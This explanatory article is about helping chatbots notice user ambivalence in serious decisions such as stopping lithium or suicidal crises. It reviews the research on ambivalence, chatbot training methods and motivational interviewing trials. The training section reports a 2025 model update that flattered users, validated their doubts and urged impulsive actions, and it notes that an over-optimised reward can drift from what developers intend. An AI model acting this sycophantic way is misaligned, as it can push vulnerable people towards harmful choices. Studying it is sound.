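# Training AI models to notice and support a user's ambivalence in high-stakes decisions

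## Ambivalence, and why it matters when people bring serious decisions to a chatbot

Ambivalence means having reasons or wishes both for and against the same act at the same time. Counsellors have long worked with it, especially in people considering giving up alcohol or drugs. It now also concerns developers of AI chatbots, because people describe decisions to chatbots while still torn about them. Some of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning a bad outcome would be grave and hard or impossible to undo. Suicide is the extreme case, but stopping a treatment, attacking someone, or leaving a partner can also be high-stakes.

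A person who takes lithium to prevent the recurring manic and depressive episodes of bipolar disorder might write to a chatbot: "I've been on lithium for two years and I'm thinking of just stopping. I feel flat all the time and I'm fine now, honestly. I do keep remembering what I put my sister through last time, though."

A chatbot could agree that it makes sense for the user to want to feel like themselves again, and that they know their own body best. It could warn that people who stop lithium can relapse, and suggest that the user speak to their psychiatrist before changing anything. Or it could observe that the user feels flat and also keeps coming back to their sister, and ask what about that time stays with them.

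The agreeing reply responds to the flatness and ignores the sister. It overrides the person's doubt by treating the decision as settled and moving them past their hesitation. The warning is accurate, but someone two years into treatment has probably heard it before. The question gives the person room to say more about the protective side, meaning their own reasons against the act that risks grave harm, without adding a new argument. A sensible reply might well combine the question with the advice about the psychiatrist.

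People who take lithium have reasons both to continue and to stop. *Facilitators and Barriers of Medication Adherence* (2022) drew on focus groups with 36 people with bipolar disorder. Their reasons for taking medication included needing treatment in the acute phase and recognising that they were ill, while their reasons against it included adverse effects and a view of medication as social control. Truedson, Vallianatou and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times*, searched the records of a London mental health service and found 123 patients who had stopped the drug at least three times between 2012 and 2022. Relapse accounted for 84% of the first restarts, and 73% of the patients were in hospital when they restarted. These patients had stopped repeatedly and were under specialist care, so the figures do not show how likely relapse is for everyone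 who stops. The records gave no reason for about half of the stops, and the researchers attributed those to the illness or to a lack of insight. Some patients stopped for serious medical reasons, including ten whose kidney function was declining at the third stop, so staying on lithium is not always the right choice.

### What ambivalence is easily confused with

Ambivalence means wanting two things that conflict. The writer of the lithium message is probably ambivalent in this sense, and probably also knows the risk and cares a good deal about the outcome. Someone who asks whether lithium is safe with a common painkiller, by contrast, lacks information, and a correct answer settles the matter. Someone who doesn't mind whether they take the tablet with breakfast or supper is indifferent. Indecision only means that someone hasn't chosen yet, for whatever reason. A patient offered two appointment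 slots may struggle to pick one without feeling any conflict about going.

The difference between ambivalence and a lack of information matters most for a chatbot, because it supplies information more readily than anything else. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a United States government manual for addiction counsellors, says that ambivalence is often the obstacle to change when outsiders suspect a lack of knowledge or skill. Many people who misuse a substance know what it does to them and keep using it.

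Indifference poses a measuring problem. Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database*, explain why a single scale from "very negative" to "very positive" cannot separate it from ambivalence: people with strong feelings both ways and people with hardly any feelings both mark the middle. Their remedy is to ask about the good and the bad separately and to combine the two ratings, P for positive and N for negative, in an index:

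ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term measures how strong the feelings are, and the second lowers the score when they are one-sided. On scales from 0 to 100, someone who rates both the attractions and the drawbacks of stopping lithium at 80 scores 80. Ratings of 10 and 10 give a score of 10, and ratings of 90 and 10 give −30. Hahn and colleagues built their database from photographs, mostly of food, but the arithmetic is the same for any subject. Software that gives each message one score for positive or negative tone has the same weakness, and could label the lithium message "neutral".

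Ambivalence also differs from uncertainty. In *Ambivalence* (2018), an article about patients deciding whether to join a clinical trial, uncertainty is an attitude held with little confidence, whereas ambivalence requires strong attitudes. *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions* (2025) reviews studies in which people had strong mixed reactions and were confident that a mixed reaction was the fitting one. Psychologists therefore distinguish potential ambivalence, which is having both positive and negative evaluations, from felt ambivalence, which is experiencing conflict between them. This makes "I'm not sure" a poor marker of ambivalence. The lithium message contains no such phrase, and its writer insists on being fine.

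Indecision and ambivalence overlap more, because ambivalent people tend to put decisions off, as Hahn and colleagues note. But a person can still be ambivalent after deciding, such as someone who chooses to stay on lithium and resents it every morning.

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for a change instead of arguing for it. In MI, change talk is what a client says in favour of the change under discussion, and sustain talk is what the client says against it. The labels depend on the change. If it is stopping lithium, the remark about flatness is change talk and the one about the sister is sustain talk. If it is committing to treatment, the labels swap.

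### How often people bring such decisions to a chatbot

The available counts cover people in acute danger and people with personal questions of every size. Neither is a count of ambivalence.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the numbers at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can shift the estimates a good deal, and that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The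 suicide estimate counts only explicit signs, so it probably leaves out people who only hint.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied the wider group of people who ask language models subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is right for them. They sorted messages by whether the user wanted the model to supply the judgement, which they call oracle use, or to help the user reach one. After a filter removed most of the impersonal material from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, 18% of the remaining prompts were subjective personal questions, so their share of all traffic was far smaller. In ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026 with 1,058 users, such questions made up 38%. Most of these questions are far from high-stakes, and the examples include fitness goals and plans for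 the evening.

The same researchers had 52 people run their own chat histories, 140,834 messages in all, through an analysis tool. Among each person's personal questions, the odds that a message asked the model for the judgement itself ("oracle use") rose by about 40% a year. Oracle use stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing, but the number of such requests rose because total messages doubled every year. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common way of using the model. One said that in times of stress or big decisions, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me." When asked their preference, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned towards being told what to do. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited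 people who already used chatbots for personal matters.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), posted on 4 August, says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. The company added that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a more directive policy for people who say they want to hurt themselves, in which the model acknowledges the feeling and steers them towards help. Neither post says which approach applies to a decision to stop taking lithium, and a question about leaving a partner may also turn out to involve danger.

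### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage, it continues a message instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that is given the start of a sentence about who was president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments of web page text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further stages of training.

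In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model example messages paired with good replies and adjust it until similar replies become more likely. Someone has to write those replies, and OpenAI had clinicians write them for mental-health prompts. A developer who wanted a model to give replies like the third one to the lithium message would need many such examples, covering different decisions in different words. Otherwise, the model might learn only to copy a detail of that reply, such as asking about a sister.

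In preference training, a person or another model reads two replies to the same message and marks the better one. In the classic method, developers use many such marks to train a reward model, which gives any reply a single score for quality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. Cheng and colleagues used DPO on four small open models. For each of 6,821 messages, they paired the original reply, which had given the user a judgement, with a new reply that left the judgement to the user, and marked the new one as better. The trained models gave fewer judgements. They also scored lower on a standard reward model, and 198 people who compared replies picked the new kind only 46% of the time. When asked instead which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, people picked the new kind 53% of the time, which is too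 close to even to count as a clear preference. People may like the lithium writer's third reply less than the first, at least when they read it.

That matters in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, each reply receives a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Lambert stresses that the reward only stands in for what the developers want. If they optimize it hard enough, it stops matching what they want. OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to the reward signals for an update of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably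 contributed, along with other changes. The tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy, and it produces the first reply in the lithium case.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. Its scores can serve as the reward during training or as the grade in a later test. Developers first need to check those scores against human ratings. Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.72, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.64 and 0.66. Clinicians also disagree about replies to people in distress. Those who rated such replies for OpenAI agreed with one another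 71% to 77% of the time.

### What the model has to do, in order

To handle the lithium message well, a model must first notice that the person is torn. Both sides appear in one short paragraph here, but in real use the person might mention the sister forty messages before the wish to stop, or in another conversation. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary talk. It had acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows long.

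Once the model has noticed the ambivalence, it must decide whether to take a side at all. The memory of the last episode is a reason to side with the treatment. A failing kidney would be a reason not to, and the model may not know about the kidney. The model must then word its reply, which can go wrong even when the decision was right, for instance by lecturing or by attributing to the person a worry they never voiced.

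Finally, developers have to test the effect on the person, which current measurements cover least. OpenAI's automated tests grade replies against the company's own description of good behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues classified messages and replies without following what people did next. To test the effect of a reply to the lithium message, developers would have to contact the writer some weeks later and ask whether they had talked to the psychiatrist, what they had decided about the drug, and whether they still regarded the decision as their own.

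## Ambivalence in people considering suicide, and how it is measured

Psychologists have described suicidal people as ambivalent since the early days of suicide research. Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow, two of the field's American founders, observed that people who consider suicide often struggle between wanting to live and wanting to die. Shneidman later wrote, judging from experience and without giving a count, that ambivalence "occurs in almost every case of suicide". *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) quotes this statement as the common view among clinicians.

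In 1977 Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck tested the observation by separately measuring the wish to live and the wish to die in patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt. Teismann's lecture slides *Schwierige psychiatrisch-psychotherapeutische Behandlungskonstellationen* (2025) list the results for the time of the attempt: 53 patients were ambivalent, 43 had no wish to live and 10 had no wish to die. Patients whose wish to die exceeded their wish to live had shown a stronger intent to die.

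*The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live* (Brown, Steer and colleagues, 2005) extended the comparison to deaths. Clinicians rated both wishes in 5,814 patients of a psychiatric outpatient clinic, 44 of whom died by suicide. The researchers split the patients into two groups by the difference between the two ratings. The suicide rate in the higher-risk group was about 6.5 times the rate in the other, and the gap remained after they adjusted for age, earlier attempts, psychiatric hospital stays, bipolar disorder, major depression and unemployment. With only 44 deaths, the exact ratio is uncertain. Because clinicians made the ratings, the study tested how well an outsider's reading of the two wishes predicts suicide. A chatbot would also be judging from the outside, with less information than the clinicians had.

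Researchers still disagree about what to call ambivalence and how to measure it. *Suicidal ambivalence* (Teismann, Siebert and Forkmann, 2024) reviewed 28 articles published between 1977 and 2023 and found no clear definition or standard measure.

### The phases of a suicidal crisis

Teismann, Britton and Forkmann built their phase model for therapists. They argue that the main theories of suicide focus on what pushes a person towards it and include little about what holds the person back. Their model covers both across three phases that lead up to and include an attempt.

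In the uncertainty phase, the person has reasons for dying, such as unbearable pain or a belief that others would be better off without them, and reasons against it. The model divides the reasons against dying into reasons for living, such as wanting to be there for a daughter, and reasons for not dying, such as a fear of pain. This phase can last for minutes or, in people with chronic suicidal thoughts, for years. Teismann and colleagues advise therapists to explore both sides in detail. The reasons for dying show what treatment has to address, and the reasons for living can help the person postpone the decision and accept support.

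The transition phase begins when the person decides to die. Nobody can predict whether or when this will happen, and it can happen before the person has resolved the conflict. *The end of ambivalence*, a close analysis of 11 interviews with patients in hospital after an attempt, found that patients stop mentioning doubt at this point in their accounts and describe a sequence of actions instead. In some studies, up to 48% of people who had attempted suicide said they acted less than ten minutes after deciding. Attention narrows to death, and some people feel numb or detached. An interruption as small as a ringing telephone can end that state and bring the ambivalence back.

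In the action phase, the person begins the attempt but may still be torn, now perhaps about whether to call for help. Ambivalence can also continue after the attempt. In the studies that Teismann and colleagues cite, 36% to 43% of survivors felt ambivalent about having survived, about 35% were glad, and 14% to 22% regretted it.

Not everyone passes through all the phases. In one study, 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported no earlier suicidal thoughts or plan. Teismann and colleagues describe the model as provisional and do not claim that it predicts who will attempt suicide. Still, the model suggests that timing matters for a chatbot. An open-ended question about reasons for living suits someone in the uncertainty phase, who may have time to answer it, but someone in the transition phase may have only minutes. Therapists prepare people for that phase with a safety plan and steps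 to keep lethal means out of reach.

### How common ambivalence is

The most quoted figure comes from *The Internal Suicide Debate Hypothesis* (Harris, McLean and colleagues, 2010), an online survey with 1,016 responses. Among highly suicidal respondents, 94% said they had, at some point in their lives, had an internal debate over whether to live or die. *Longitudinal Development of Reasons for Living and Dying With Suicide Attempters* (Gysin-Maillart, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) notes that 22% of the survey's non-suicidal respondents also reported such a debate. The survey used people's wishes to live and to die when sorting them into these two groups, which probably widened the gap. Because the question covered a whole lifetime, the 94% figure doesn't measure how many suicidal people are torn at any given moment.

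A second high figure needs more caution. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* (Macintyre, Mansell and colleagues, 2021) cites a South Korean study for ambivalence in 85.4% of 888 people who had come to an emergency department after an attempt. Kim's 2017 thesis, *Classification of Korean Suicide Attempters and Comparison of Characteristics between Subgroups*, seems to be an earlier version of that study and covered 900 people at 17 hospitals. Kim used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and it placed about 81% of them in a group with little planning and "ambivalence towards death". But only half of that group, about 40% of the full sample, reported both wanting and not wanting to die at the time of the attempt, and this doesn't count any ambivalent people in the other group. The 85.4% may therefore be the share of people in a similar cluster, not the share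 who were ambivalent.

Mishara, Bardon and Dupont (2016) avoided relying on memory by studying security-camera recordings of 60 people before and during an attempt. Trained observers saw possible signs of ambivalence in 45 of them (75%). Some people hesitated for a long time, and others began to leave and then came back. The recordings include people who died and so could not be interviewed afterwards. But they show only behaviour, so the observers had to guess, for example, whether a person who paused was torn or was waiting until nobody was near.

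Text messages come closer to what people think during a crisis. Van Wyk and Gibson (2022), in *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, read 125 conversations (5,933 messages) between suicidal young people in New Zealand and the counsellors of a text helpline. One young person wrote, "Part of me wants to and part of me doesn't". Others were less direct, and often used words such as "maybe", "not yet" and "probably" when counsellors asked whether they intended to act. Van Wyk and Gibson looked for themes and did not count how many people were ambivalent. A count would have been weak evidence about suicidal people in general, because everyone in the sample had chosen to contact a helpline. People who write to a chatbot about suicide may resemble this group more than they resemble hospital patients, but nobody has established that.

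Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026) conducted the first interview study of the phase model, *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*. They interviewed 15 people at a psychiatric hospital in Iran who had attempted suicide within the previous three months. Thirteen described ambivalence before the attempt, seven during it and ten afterwards. Twelve said the decision came suddenly. One recalled that the doubts had been "not resolved, just … silenced".

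All 15 participants could name reasons for living and for dying, including the two who described no inner conflict. Those two showed potential ambivalence without reporting felt ambivalence, so a chatbot could find reasons for living in someone who doesn't feel torn. The same relationships often appeared on both sides. Participants stayed alive for their children or parents, but also named family and marital conflict as a main reason for dying. A chatbot that mentions someone's family as a reason to live could therefore be bringing up the source of their distress.

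These interviews fit the phase model well, but they were not a neutral test of it. The researchers, who included Teismann, based their questions on the model and sorted the answers into categories taken from it. They also reported findings that did not fit. Only six participants found the conflict exhausting, and none said that it had intensified their suicidal thoughts, although the model would suggest that it does.

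Interviews and surveys of this kind depend on memory, and memories of a crisis can change depending on what happened afterward. Someone who is glad to have survived may remember more doubt than they felt, and someone who is ashamed may describe a long-considered act as sudden. Retrospective reports also can't establish the order of thoughts that occurred within a few minutes. Most importantly, only survivors can give these reports. People who die by suicide may have been less ambivalent or may have decided more slowly, and interviews with survivors can't show whether they did.

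### Two ratings instead of one

Rudd and Bryan (2022), in *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, recommend a simple way to measure ambivalence in an interview. The clinician asks the person to rate their current wish to die, then their wish to live, from 1 (none) to 10 (very strong), and discusses the reasons behind each rating. Repeating both questions over time shows which wish has changed. They intend this to supplement standard risk questionnaires, which predict suicidal behaviour poorly. Some people conceal their suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, and others answer truthfully when the thoughts have receded.

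Researchers can combine the two ratings into a difference score or an ambivalence index. The difference score subtracts the wish to live from the wish to die, so it shows which way the person leans and by how much. Griffin's ambivalence index, which Hahn and colleagues applied to photographs, is (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P is the wish to live and N is the wish to die.

Suppose one person rates the wish to die at 8 and the wish to live at 7. The average is 7.5 and the gap is 1, so the index is 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. A second person rates the wish to die at 2 and the wish to live at 1. The average is 1.5 and the gap is again 1, so the index is 0.5. The difference score is 1 for both people.

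A single risk score based on the difference would be the same for these two people. The first wants to live almost as strongly as they want to die, and a counsellor could ask about the reasons for the 7. The second has hardly any wish to die but also no wish to live, since the scale starts at 1. *Strategies to Stay Alive*, an interview study, describes people in a similar state who felt neither acutely suicidal nor invested in living. The study calls this "ambivalence", although by the usual definition it is closer to indifference. Some of these people attempted suicide while they felt that way, so a low ambivalence index does not mean that someone is safe.

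Griffin's index loses information too, because it ignores direction. Someone with a wish to die of 8 and a wish to live of 3 scores 0.5, and so does someone with the ratings reversed, although the first is probably in far more danger. It therefore makes sense to keep both ratings, including in software that monitors conversations with a chatbot. If the software gives each conversation a single risk score, it may correctly flag the person with ratings of 8 and 7, but the score won't indicate to the chatbot that this person also has strong reasons to live.

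### Whether ambivalence protects people or marks higher risk

Teismann and colleagues think it is good when a suicidal person is still ambivalent instead of leaning towards death. Kovacs and Beck's results support this view, as does Brown and colleagues' outpatient study, in which the balance between the wish to live and the wish to die predicted suicide. Gysin-Maillart and colleagues cite earlier studies that followed people over time and found that those with few reasons for living were more likely to develop suicidal thoughts and to attempt suicide.

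Other longitudinal studies link ambivalence to greater suicide risk. *Dynamic association between suicidal ambivalence and suicide risk* (Fartacek, Fartacek and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,776 daily ratings from 16 former psychiatric inpatients who had attempted suicide. Ambivalence and the wish to die both predicted how perceived suicide risk would change by the next day, and the researchers concluded that both drive risk. However, the sample was very small, and the outcome was perceived risk rather than attempts.

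In *Ambivalence about living and the risk for future suicide attempts*, Naherniak, Bhaskaran and colleagues used records of 5,655 people who had come to psychiatric emergency services at two Canadian hospitals. Of these, 158 returned after a suicide attempt within six months. Compared with people who were not suicidal at the first visit, those who were ambivalent about living had 2.57 times the odds of such an attempt, and those with an active desire for death had 3.75 times the odds. The margins of error overlap, so the study doesn't clearly show that the ambivalent group was at lower risk than the group with an active desire for death. Naherniak and colleagues warn that separating the groups may lead clinicians to underestimate the danger to ambivalent patients.

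Much of the dispute over whether ambivalence signals higher suicide risk or protects against it comes from comparing ambivalent people with different groups. Someone who rates their wish to die at 8 and their wish to live at 7 is at higher risk than someone with ratings of 1 and 8, but probably at lower risk than someone with ratings of 8 and 1. Ambivalence will therefore look like a sign of risk in a study that compares ambivalent people with those who have no wish to die, and will tend to look protective in one that compares them with those who only want to die.

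Ambivalence can also shift within a day. Teismann and colleagues cite a study that measured suicidal thoughts ten times a day for a week, in which 36% of the variation in active suicidal thoughts came from changes within the same person. If an argument lowers someone's wish to live from 7 to 3 while their wish to die stays at 8, the gap grows from 1 to 5 in one evening. Their earlier wish to live may have protected them until then, but it didn't guarantee their safety that night. When a user writes "part of me doesn't want to", a chatbot can ask about that part, but it should stay just as alert to the danger.

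It is less clear that adding to a person's reasons for living reduces risk. Gysin-Maillart and colleagues followed 120 people for two years after a suicide attempt, half of whom had received a short therapy designed for such patients. The number of reasons for dying was linked to new attempts and suicidal thoughts, while the number of reasons for living was not. The average number of reasons for dying fell from 2.32 to 0.51 in the therapy group and from 1.90 to 1.04 in the control group. The number of reasons for living hardly changed in either group.

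The study counted up to five reasons for living and five for dying, but did not measure how strongly people held them. Nearly everyone could name at least one reason for living at the start, so the count may have been too crude to pick up a protective effect. Still, the result is a reason not to train a chatbot to collect as many reasons for living as it can while ignoring the pain behind the reasons for dying. Rudd and Bryan point to research in which suicidal thoughts may have eased faster when people's crisis plans included their reasons for living. Trials of motivational interviewing with suicidal people test more directly whether drawing out such reasons in conversation helps.

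## How motivational interviewing responds to ambivalence, and what trials found

The psychologist William Miller introduced motivational interviewing in 1983 to counsel people with drinking problems. He pictured a client's motives as a pair of scales, which the counsellor could tip by getting the client to voice reasons for change. Counsellors have since used the method in other areas, including drug use, gambling, diet and medication. Miller and Rose (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*, count more than 200 randomised trials. The method's effects on substance misuse are small to moderate and vary between studies, according to *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (2026). Far fewer trials have involved suicidal people, and those give less reason for confidence in the method.

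### The method, step by step

A counsellor using MI works through four overlapping processes. Engaging means building a relationship in which the client feels understood. Focusing means agreeing on what to talk about. Evoking means inviting change talk and building on it. Planning means helping the client settle on concrete steps.

The counsellor uses four skills throughout: open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. An open question invites more than a yes or no. An affirmation names a strength or an effort, and SAMHSA advises counsellors to start it with "you" instead of "I". A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said, while a complex reflection adds a guess at the meaning behind it, which the client can correct. SAMHSA recommends at least two reflections for every open question. A summary gathers several things the client said, so the counsellor has to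 choose which ones to include.

Suppose the person who wrote the lithium message talks to a counsellor, who starts with a complex reflection, "You've kept this up for two years, and it's been harder on you than people realise." The writer answers that nobody ever asks about the flatness, only about whether they've taken the tablets. That is a reason for stopping, so the exchange has slightly strengthened the case against lithium. But the writer can now see that the counsellor is not just there to enforce the prescription.

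The counsellor then asks if they could talk about what to do before changing anything, and the writer agrees. Their focus is now whether the writer should take the problem to the psychiatrist first or stop lithium alone. In this conversation, change talk is anything the writer says in favour of seeing the psychiatrist, and sustain talk is anything in favour of stopping alone. They leave open whether the writer should take lithium for life, which the counsellor is in no position to judge.

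To evoke change talk, the counsellor says, "You mentioned your sister. What stays with you from that time?" The writer says their sister slept on their floor for three weeks, and adds, "I don't want to do that to her again." The counsellor reflects, "You want to protect her." The writer agrees, then says, "But I can't feel like this for the rest of my life."

Here the counsellor could use a double-sided reflection, which states both halves of the ambivalence: "You can't go on feeling this flat, and you don't want your sister to go through that again." Counsellors usually join the halves with "and", because "but" seems to cancel what came before it. They put the change talk last because people tend to respond to what they heard last. The writer says, "I suppose I could tell my psychiatrist how bad it is. I've never really said."

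The counsellor can now move to planning and ask what the writer would want to say at the appointment. The writer decides to ring on Monday and keep taking the tablets until then.

The writer has now produced most of the main kinds of change talk. Not wanting to put the sister through it again is both a desire and a reason, "I could tell my psychiatrist" shows ability, and the promise to ring on Monday is a commitment. The remaining kind is need, as in "I have to sort this out before I get ill again". SAMHSA also lists activation ("I'm ready to ring") and taking steps ("I've made the appointment"), but tells counsellors not to worry about classifying statements during a session.

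If the counsellor had said that stopping lithium is dangerous, the writer might well have replied that they'd been fine for a year. An ambivalent person already knows both sides, and tends to argue for one when someone else argues for the other. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a review, describes the idea behind MI as the hypothesis that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say. If that is right, a sound argument from the counsellor can backfire by prompting the client to argue the opposite.

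*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. The researchers studied recordings of 14 Dutch patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, all of whom had relapsed after not taking their medication as prescribed. One patient planned to stop the medication after finding a job. The therapist pointed out that the patient's mother thought the medication was very important. The patient replied that in a home of their own, "no one can say anything about that".

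MI counsellors can give information, including about the risk of relapse, but they ask permission first or wait for the client to ask. In the Dutch sessions, information deepened the conversation when it fitted the patient's concerns. When it didn't, the therapist could seem like the expert in charge, and a few times the patient withdrew.

### Which questions bring out which side

Dobber and colleagues also examined the technique statement by statement. Coders labelled what therapists and patients said in 66 sessions, and the researchers calculated how often each kind of therapist statement led directly to each kind of patient statement. Change talk here means talk in favour of taking the medication. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

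| What the therapist said | Change talk next | Sustain talk next | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about taking medication | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| Question about not taking it | 8% | 58% | 35% |
| Question about both sides | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| Reflection in favour of taking it | 74% | 2% | 24% |
| Reflection in favour of not taking it | 5% | 67% | 29% |
| Double-sided reflection | 29% | 24% | 47% |
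| Affirmation, support, emphasis on the patient's control, or asking permission | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Confrontation, warning, orders, opinions, or advice without permission | 7% | 4% | 90% |

Patients mostly kept talking about whichever side of their ambivalence the therapist had raised. This is partly because people who are asked about a drug's benefits tend to talk about benefits, and their answers may mean very little. One therapist asked, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" Dobber and colleagues judged the change talk that followed such prompts too artificial to be useful. They saw signs of a real shift, such as patients arguing themselves into taking the medication, in only six of the 14 patients, mostly after a long stretch of conversation.

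Double-sided reflections led to change talk only slightly more often than to sustain talk. They show a client that the counsellor has heard both sides, but they seem a weak way to strengthen one side over the other.

The bottom row doesn't fit well with MI's claim that arguing provokes counterarguments. If that were so, confrontation and warnings should have often led to sustain talk, but they did so only 4% of the time. The analysis covers only the next statement, so it would miss a patient who says "yes" to a warning and objects two minutes later. Even so, these sessions don't support the idea that people immediately push back against each argument.

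### Evoking compared with an even-handed weighing

In a decisional balance, the counsellor deliberately gives both sides equal attention. Miller and Rose trace the procedure to Benjamin Franklin, who described it in 1772 to a friend facing a difficult choice. Franklin listed reasons for and against in two columns over several days, then struck out reasons that balanced each other until he could see which side had reasons left. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann developed a counselling version in the 1970s. Today it is usually a table with four cells, which for the lithium writer would hold the advantages and disadvantages of stopping and of continuing.

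Early descriptions of MI included the advice to "explore ambivalence", and some counsellors did so with a decisional balance. Miller and Rose now advise against using one when the counsellor wants to encourage a change and the client is still torn. They reserve it for decisions on which the counsellor means to stay neutral, such as whether to donate an organ.

One review of studies up to 2012 includes a trial with 131 students whose drinking put them at risk. Some completed a decisional balance, which weighs the pros and cons of changing, in person. Others did so in writing, and the rest only answered the researchers' questions. Neither version had changed the students' drinking after two weeks or six months. In a larger trial of 509 heavy drinkers, motivational interviewing alone reduced drinking, but motivational interviewing with a decisional balance added did no better than the control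 condition. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded students of what they gained from drinking.

Four experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer suggest that the effect of weighing pros and cons depends on whether the person has already decided. People still considering whether to pursue a personal goal became less committed to it after thinking through its pros and cons, while people who had already decided became more committed, apparently because they defended their choice. A trial at a fitness centre fits this pattern, since existing members kept up their attendance better if they had gone through its pros and cons by telephone.

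In one apparent exception, college students drank less after an interview that used a decisional balance, while their condom use, which the interview did not cover, stayed the same. After the decisional balance, the interviewer asked about each student's most important reasons for drinking less, so the session had turned into evoking.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. In a five-year study of people recovering from alcohol problems, those who had not weighed the pros and cons of drinking were twice as likely to stay in remission, but people who were struggling may have had more reason to weigh them. Two meta-analyses of trials with student drinkers differ on whether a decisional balance helps. Miller and Rose argue that the favourable one misclassified two trials and that most of its other trials could not isolate the effect. Their criticism is specific and seems fair, though Miller is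 not a neutral judge of MI.

None of these studies involved suicide or stopping a medicine, and it is unclear how their findings would apply to those decisions. The undecided people in the experiments became less committed to the goal they were considering. If that goal is to stop lithium, an even-handed discussion might weaken the wish to stop, which would be protective. But the same discussion might make someone who has already decided to stop more determined.

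### How raters score a counsellor's technique

A counsellor may believe they are practising MI when they are mostly giving advice, so researchers use trained raters to score session recordings. Most studies use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity scale (MITI), which relies partly on counts. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) lists the thresholds from version 3.1.1.

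Under these thresholds, at least 90% of a beginner's scored statements should be consistent with MI, at least 50% of their questions should be open, and at least 40% of their reflections should be complex. Beginners should also make at least one reflection per question. For a competent counsellor, the figures rise to 100%, 70% and 50%, with two reflections per question. A counsellor who asks ten questions (six open) and makes twelve reflections (six complex) has 60% open questions, 50% complex reflections and 1.2 reflections per question. That counsellor meets the beginner threshold on all three measures but the competence threshold only for complex reflections.

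The thresholds come from expert opinion. Janssen and colleagues note that counsellors in many studies failed to reach them, and that clients sometimes did well anyway.

A more serious weakness is that these counts don't record which side of the ambivalence the counsellor reflects. "You're worn out by feeling flat" and "You want to protect your sister" can both count as complex reflections and raise the score equally. In the Dutch medication sessions, a reflection that favoured not taking the drug led to more talk against taking it 67% of the time. A counsellor could therefore score well while helping the lithium writer talk themselves into stopping.

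A later version, MITI 4, partly addresses this. Raters also judge, from 1 to 5, how well the counsellor cultivates change talk, softens sustain talk, and shows empathy and partnership. The MITI still does not count client statements, so measuring whether the client produced more change talk requires a longer instrument, such as the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code or the MI-SCOPE. The same limitation applies when developers use MITI scores as a reward for a chatbot.

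### Does change talk lead to change?

According to the theory behind MI, good technique brings out change talk, and change talk leads to change. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested both links by combining 36 primary studies (3,025 participants). Most of the studies concerned alcohol or drugs, and in three quarters of the samples the participants were not seeking treatment. The researchers obtained correlations directly from nearly all the original teams, which reduced the risk of counting only the results those teams had chosen to publish.

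Here, "MI-consistent" statements include open questions, reflections and affirmations, and "MI-inconsistent" ones include confrontation, warnings and unrequested advice. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| More MI-consistent statements and more change talk | 0.55 |
| More MI-consistent statements and more sustain talk | 0.40 |
| More MI-inconsistent statements and more sustain talk | 0.16 |
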